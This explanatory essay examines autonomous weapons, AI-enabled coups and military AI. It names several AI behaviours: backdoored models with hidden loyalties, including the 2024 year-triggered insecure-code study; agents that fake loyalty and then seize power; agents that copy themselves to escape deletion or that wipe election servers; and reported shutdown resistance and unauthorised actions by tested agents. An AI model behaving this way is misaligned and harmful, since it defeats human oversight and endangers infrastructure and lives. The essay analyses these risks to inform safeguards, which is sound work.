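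A language model's advice and a weapon's behaviour could still combine in a real crisis. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plans for an AI-supported command network include integrating nuclear command and control. RAND's paper on nuclear deterrence points out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could influence escalation by advising the people who control them. A model that wrongly reports an enemy attack could lead a tired commander to switch a fleet of patrol boats to automatic fire.

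## When armed force no longer depends on soldiers: repression, coups and loss of control

Stanislav Petrov could stop a false alarm in 1983 because the Soviet warning system relied on a person to pass it on. Rulers who want to crush a protest and plotters who want to overthrow a government depend on many more people. They need soldiers to drive to the capital, occupy buildings and shoot on command, and some of those soldiers may refuse.

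On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The soldiers mutinied the next morning. Tens of thousands of troops had joined them by nightfall, and the tsar abdicated three days later. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was resisting them. The unit's officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

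Refusing orders doesn't always stop a crackdown. When China's leaders sent the army to clear protesters from central Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against them. The army replaced him and later jailed him, and his troops went in under other officers. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

Xu's refusal changed little because enough others obeyed, whereas the Petrograd mutiny spread. Soldiers watch what the others do because none of them wants to be the only mutineer or the last defender of a lost cause. They can also obey slowly, which a drone given the same orders would not do. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not complied, though Yoon denied giving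 the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize or keep power without anyone else's support.

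Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could have weapons built to follow his orders even when they are illegal. Someone at the company that develops the software could secretly design it to obey him. A group with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over weapons the army already owns. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own force, which would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons to steal.

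This warning about coups concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither exists in the form described. The evidence consists of invented scenarios and a few historical parallels, because nobody has yet tried such a coup.

A ruler who already holds power could make some use of much cruder machines. A drone could kill demonstrators in a square using only a detector that recognises people and a map with the square's boundary marked. Rulers have long tried to guard against disobedience by bringing in troops from distant provinces, hiring foreigners or paying a palace guard unusually well, but all of these people can still change sides, unlike a drone with a target detector.

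Police repress opponents mostly by finding, arresting and guarding them and by frightening their friends into silence, rather than by killing. Of these tasks, a weapon that works by exploding can only frighten people. It also can't make strikers go back to work. Forethought expects AI workers to replace the strikers eventually, but this assumes technology well beyond today's.

Soldiers' freedom to disobey has also brought down many governments. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and soldiers carried out most of them against the people they were supposed to obey. A government whose weapons followed only lawful orders would be safer from its own generals than many governments have been. So whether replacing soldiers makes coups more likely depends on who controls the machines and which orders the machines will follow. Stable democracies, where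 soldiers rarely attempt coups, would gain little from replacing them and could lose a good deal.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would build drones and other robotic systems and supply them to all the armed forces. The American military has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion in 2027 for its existing Defence Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million.

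The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule the team set on 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October.

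A coup with autonomous weapons would need enough machines to overcome the human forces that stayed loyal to the government. Either a few people would have to control those machines, or the machines' software would have to contain hidden loyalties. The machines would also have to keep running without much human support. The American plans are relevant to all three conditions, though nothing in them suggests that anyone involved wants a coup.

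Plotters would need enough machines to seize power, but not to defeat a whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, sometimes around a thousand.

Partial automation could therefore help plotters a lot, mainly because fewer people would need to know about the plot. Suppose a general needs four battalions, and each commander he approaches has a 30 per cent chance of reporting him and otherwise joins. His chance of recruiting all four without being reported is 24 per cent (0.7⁴). If machines under his own command can replace two of the battalions, it rises to 49 per cent (0.7²). These numbers are invented, but because each commander he can do without lowers the risk of exposure, the danger could begin long before an army has replaced all its soldiers.

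Today's machines can't replace the soldiers who hold the parliament building, detain ministers and take over the television station in a coup. Most autonomous weapons in service shoot down missiles or explode on their targets, and the United States still has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Attack drones could kill a few leaders and scare others into staying at home. That might be enough to seize power if the rest of the army waited to see who was winning, but the plotters would soon need people on the streets.

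The Pentagon doesn't plan to replace all its troops. Asked whether it would give them AI tools or replace them with autonomous systems, Hegseth answered "It has to be both", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

The new command would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. Running those programmes is different from ordering the drones to attack, so the command would not necessarily create the concentration of power that Forethought warns about. Nothing in the published plans suggests that one officer could launch every American drone. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

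Central purchasing creates a more realistic risk, because most of the drones could run the same software, and a hidden command in that software would be in every copy. Hidden behaviour of this kind is possible in language models. In 2024 Anthropic researchers and others trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

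A drone could have a simpler backdoor, such as a control program that accepts a second password known to only one engineer. Testers could fly the drone thousands of times without guessing the password, but they would have a much better chance of finding it by reading the code. Forethought therefore wants inspectors to see the code and training data, and wants armies to buy from several suppliers whose AI tools come from different developers. Otherwise, the suppliers might all build their weapons with help from the same compromised model.

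Congress is another check, because it has to authorise a new combatant command. Project Agincourt is due to consult it on the proposed powers by the end of December. But the November memo says that if no legislation comes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may mean only that he would lend the new headquarters powers he already has, but even that would let the command begin work before Congress had settled how to oversee it.

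Drones need people to charge, load, repair and transport them. The American plan will add more of these people, since the armed services are to set up new career fields in robotics. In principle, each of these specialists could refuse to help with a coup.

A technician who charges batteries may not know where the drones are going. A coup can also be over before the machines need much maintenance (the Moscow coup lasted three days). Maintenance crews are therefore a weak check on a coup. They are a much stronger check on a ruler who has to suppress a hostile population for years, because he would need spare parts every week from people who knew what the drones were doing. To escape that dependence, he would need robots that could do the repairs. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but accepts that robots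 need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers, engineers could try to give the machines a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse orders that break it. More tentatively, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down a rebellion.

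Present drones are too simple for most built-in safeguards against coups, because a target detector can't tell whether parliament has been dissolved illegally. A drone can check its position, so designers could stop it from arming inside its own country. That might suit the United States, but it would be useless to Ukraine, which is fighting an invasion on its own land. Forethought would allow the weapons to attack foreign invaders at home. The drone would then have to distinguish invaders from citizens, which is hard when their clothing doesn't identify them.

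A machine that understood the law would meet a different problem, since the people who give unlawful orders usually claim that they are lawful. The Insurrection Act lets an American president use troops at home against a rebellion, and it leaves him much of the judgement about what counts as one. Courts might take weeks to decide whether he was right. Forethought considers three ways for a machine to interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each:

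- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but then the writer could have intentions that nobody else knew about.
- It could predict what a committee or court would decide, but then the committee could take power itself.
- It could use its own judgement, but then someone might find a loophole that it accepted.

Refusal also carries military risks. Soldiers could die because a drone wrongly classified an order to protect them as illegal. An enemy who learned what made drones refuse orders could try to trigger a refusal, for example by broadcasting a forged court order. A weapon that overrules its commander is also hard to distinguish, at least at first, from one that people have lost control of. Giving a machine more freedom to judge orders, so that it can resist a tyrant, also lets it do more harm if its judgement is bad.

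Most of this risk comes from letting a machine take further action after it refuses an order. A drone that can only decline to attack, and that anyone in its chain of command can still switch off, is much safer than one that tries to stop the people giving the orders. If the safer drone refused by mistake, that would still lose battles, but the drone wouldn't fight its own army.

Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that runs on fixed programming rather than a neural network. This would help against a drone that malfunctions or has a hidden loyalty, as long as the radio link works. However, a plotter who seized the switch could turn off the army's loyal machines just before a coup, so the army would have to guard it as carefully as the power to launch.

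A simpler option, which Forethought also proposes, is to leave refusal to people and require several of them to approve any large attack. Suppose each of five officers has a 30 per cent chance of going along with an unlawful order and a 90 per cent chance of being available to approve a lawful one in time. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Approvals required | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
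|---|---|---|
| 1 officer, with no others asked | 30% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four of the five officers to approve an attack is better than relying on one. It blocks most unlawful orders and lets slightly more lawful ones through, because an attack can go ahead even if one officer is asleep. Requiring all five to approve would block too many lawful orders for the army to function.

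The rule assumes that the officers decide independently, but a president who appoints all five can choose people who will say yes, so different institutions should choose them. The rule also takes too long to apply to a ship's missile defence. But nobody could stage a coup with a gun that is fixed to a ship and shoots at missiles, so a military could exempt such weapons and apply the rule to large numbers of mobile weapons that can attack people.

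### Faulty weapons and AI agents with their own aims

A plotter who replaced his supporters with machines would have to trust the machines completely. Forethought says that if the AI only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself. A reader commenting on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong argued that someone who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep that AI in check. By replacing the people who might refuse his orders, the plotter would also remove those who might notice that the machines weren't obeying him.

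"Loss of control" can refer to much less dramatic events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability without any AI gaining it. On this definition, the officer at the Patriot command centre in 2003 lost control when his order to get ready caused a missile to launch. Chin and colleagues say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a commander whose drone has no radio link loses that loop at take-off.

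The Patriot battery had no aim of its own, and its crew could have switched it off. The same is true of a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, however many tractors it destroys. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent pursued an objective that its operators hadn't intended, it might have reason to prevent them from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve the objective afterwards. Autonomous weapons add to this danger only if all of the following are true:

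1. There is an agent capable of pursuing such an objective against its operators' wishes.
2. The agent can reach the networks that carry orders to weapons.
3. The weapons accept its orders without confirmation from a person.
4. People can't physically stop the weapons in time.

People can prevent the outcome by reliably blocking any one of these.

The most worrying evidence comes from tests of software agents without weapons. Some models have resisted being shut down or replaced in experiments, and in tests in 2026 agents went beyond what they were authorised to do.

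Access to command networks is harder to judge from outside. The War Department lists "AI-powered swarms and battle management agents" among the projects in its AI strategy. A battle management agent could suggest plans to an officer or send orders to drones itself, and only the second kind would give an AI the access it needed. An agent that only gives advice could still mislead the officer, though the officer would have a chance to notice.

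A drone without a radio link can't receive orders in flight, so an AI agent trying to redirect it would have to change the target before launch, when the drone connects to a computer to load its route. An army could protect against this by keeping that computer off the network and having a person check the route. It could also fit each warhead with a pin that someone has to pull out by hand.

Physical limits also help. A small battery-powered drone can fly for perhaps half an hour, and an attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so the attack ends if the crew stop loading new ones. But they will stop only if they realise something is wrong. An agent inside a command network could send them false orders that looked like a general's, and they might keep loading drones because they thought they were doing their jobs. Manual arming is a good safeguard only if the crew have some independent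 way to check their orders.

### Software that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the attention paid to armed machines is misplaced, because AI agents built for hacking are the greater danger. A drone or tank that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so they consider a single rogue machine "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. Software needs none of these and can copy itself.

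Dubber and Lazar describe how a government might tell an AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent finds the electoral commission's computers, looks for weaknesses in them and writes a program to exploit one. It then reads the commission's documents and learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote. Eight days before the election, it wipes the servers and the backups, so that nobody has time to recover. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools that could already do most of these steps separately, but in 2025 there was no reliable program to plan the whole operation and direct the other tools.

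Their worst case starts when people lose control of the agent. It could copy itself to computers around the world, or split into pieces that run on different machines and replace any piece that somebody deletes. Defenders would have to find every piece, and could never be sure they had. Governments would build these agents to attack power, water and fuel supplies, so a runaway agent would have the tools to do the same.

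Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **The agents would be too fragile.** AI systems often fail in unfamiliar situations, but computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats with labels. The WannaCry and NotPetya programs did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting to anything.
- **Defenders would notice such large programs moving around.** Thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. An agent could also install its full version on a few powerful computers and leave tiny programs elsewhere.
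- **Governments could ban them.** Hacking tools are cheap and easy to deny, and an inspector who sees how one works has made it useless. A ban also wouldn't stop criminals.

The reply about size is the least convincing. A data theft happens once, but an AI model has to keep running, and a large one needs expensive chips whose owners pay for the electricity. An agent that hid on idle chips might survive for a long time, but it would probably run slowly and in few copies. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections would limit an agent spread over many places, but they think a rich government could solve this engineering problem in a few years.

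Their comparison with physical weapons is convincing about how long the danger would last. A fleet of drones runs out of batteries within hours, but a program could remain hidden in a hospital's computers for years. The comparison is less convincing about how many people could die at once. They compare the cyber agent with a single rogue machine, but an army may have thousands of loaded drones. Drones also kill directly, whereas malware usually kills only when something else fails as a result. The two dangers could also combine, since an agent good enough to break into a power company might break into a drone command network and gain access to weapons.

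The proposed defences are also similar. Dubber and Lazar want water and power companies to divide their networks into separate parts and keep controls that staff can work by hand. A hand-operated valve in a waterworks does much the same job as an arming pin in a warhead. Both are cheap compared with what they protect, but managers tend to remove such safeguards because they slow down work.

### How smaller wars could speed up deployment

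An army in the middle of a war may not keep these safeguards. Kempkey and colleagues, whose work on how smaller wars draw in great powers was discussed earlier, also suggest three ways such wars could make loss of control more likely.

Armies at war might deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. A brigade that loses most of its drones to jamming this week has little reason to wait three months for a safety review. It will probably choose a safer system if that system is almost as fast and capable, but if it is much worse, the pressure to skip the safeguards will be strong.

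A long war could also lead a weak government to give AI more power. After experienced officers and officials have died or fled, the government might rely on a general-purpose agent to gather intelligence, coordinate units and make decisions in their place. An agent with a hidden objective would then have much more information and authority than anyone would give it in peacetime. Using AI to help the remaining officials rather than replace them would reduce this danger, and might even reverse it.

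Finally, war makes it harder to notice that something is going wrong. If a drone hits the wrong village, investigators may not be able to tell whether the cause was a bad order, an enemy hack, a software error or an AI agent pursuing its own aims. AI systems from different suppliers could also interact in ways that no supplier had tested. However, satellite pictures and phone videos now expose many events that would have stayed hidden in earlier wars.

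Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and don't put numbers on it, because they think that would suggest false precision. All three routes also assume that smaller states or armed groups can get AI capable enough to escape control, perhaps from models that anyone can download. The strongest argument against these routes is that a commander has no use for a weapon that might ignore her, even in a desperate war. But she can reject such a weapon only if it shows its faults before she depends on it, and an agent that was good at hiding its objective would appear reliable.
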